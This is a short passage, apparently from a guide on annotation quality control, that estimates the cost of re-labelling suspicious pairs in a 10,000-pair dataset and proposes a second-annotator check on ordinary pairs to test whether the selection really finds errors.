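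For a project of 10,000 pairs, 500 random repeats and 1,000 second labels on suspicious pairs would add 15% to the labelling work. The developer should also give some ordinary pairs to a second annotator. If annotators disagree about those as often as about the suspicious ones, the selection isn't finding errors, and the money would be better spent on labelling new pairs.
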